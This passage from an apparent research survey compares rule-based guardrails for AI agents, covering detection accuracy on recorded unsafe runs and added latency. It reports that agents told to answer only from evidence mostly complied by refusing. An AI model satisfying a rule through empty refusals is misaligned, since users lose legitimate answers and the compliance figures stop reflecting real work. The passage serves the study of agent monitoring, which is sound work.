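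An agent can also comply with a rule by refusing to answer. In a separate experiment on questions about code, Elkoussy and Perez required every name in an answer to appear in an earlier tool result. When they told Gemma-4-31B to answer only from retrieved evidence or refuse, the share of compliant answers rose from 1.6 to 13.1 percent, but only 3.4 percent were both compliant and correct. Most of the additional compliant answers were refusals, which satisfy the rule because they contain no names.

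Contracts also did well at identifying unsafe behaviour in recorded runs. On R-Judge, a set of 571 such runs, 97 percent of the runs that ContrAgent flagged were unsafe, and it found 87 percent of all unsafe runs. Its F1 score, which combines these two measures, was 91.8 percent, compared with 74.4 for GPT-4o and about 89 for humans. The contracts came from the benchmark's own list of risk types, so they described the relevant risks well. ContrAgent mostly missed cases where the risk lay in the meaning of the text. AgentAuditor, which uses a language model with a memory of earlier cases, scored higher.

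### Time per decision

Checking a rule takes far less time than running a language model. AgentSpec took 1 to 3 milliseconds to evaluate its conditions, in runs that lasted 10 to 25 seconds. ContrAgent's median check took about 0.1 milliseconds on SOPBench and 0.6 milliseconds on τ²-bench, where it evaluated 43 contracts before each call. SOPBench tasks took 135 milliseconds longer with ContrAgent, which is much more than a few checks would take. Most of the extra time probably went to further model calls after refusals.

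With Qwen3-32B, ordinary τ-bench tasks took an average of 333 seconds without a guardrail, 409 with AgentSpec, 480 with Agent-C and 494 with DynaGuard. Kamath and colleagues don't report how much of Agent-C's time the solver used. But AgentSpec added 76 seconds per task although its checks take only milliseconds, so much of the delay probably comes from agents making new attempts and continuing conversations that would otherwise have ended earlier.
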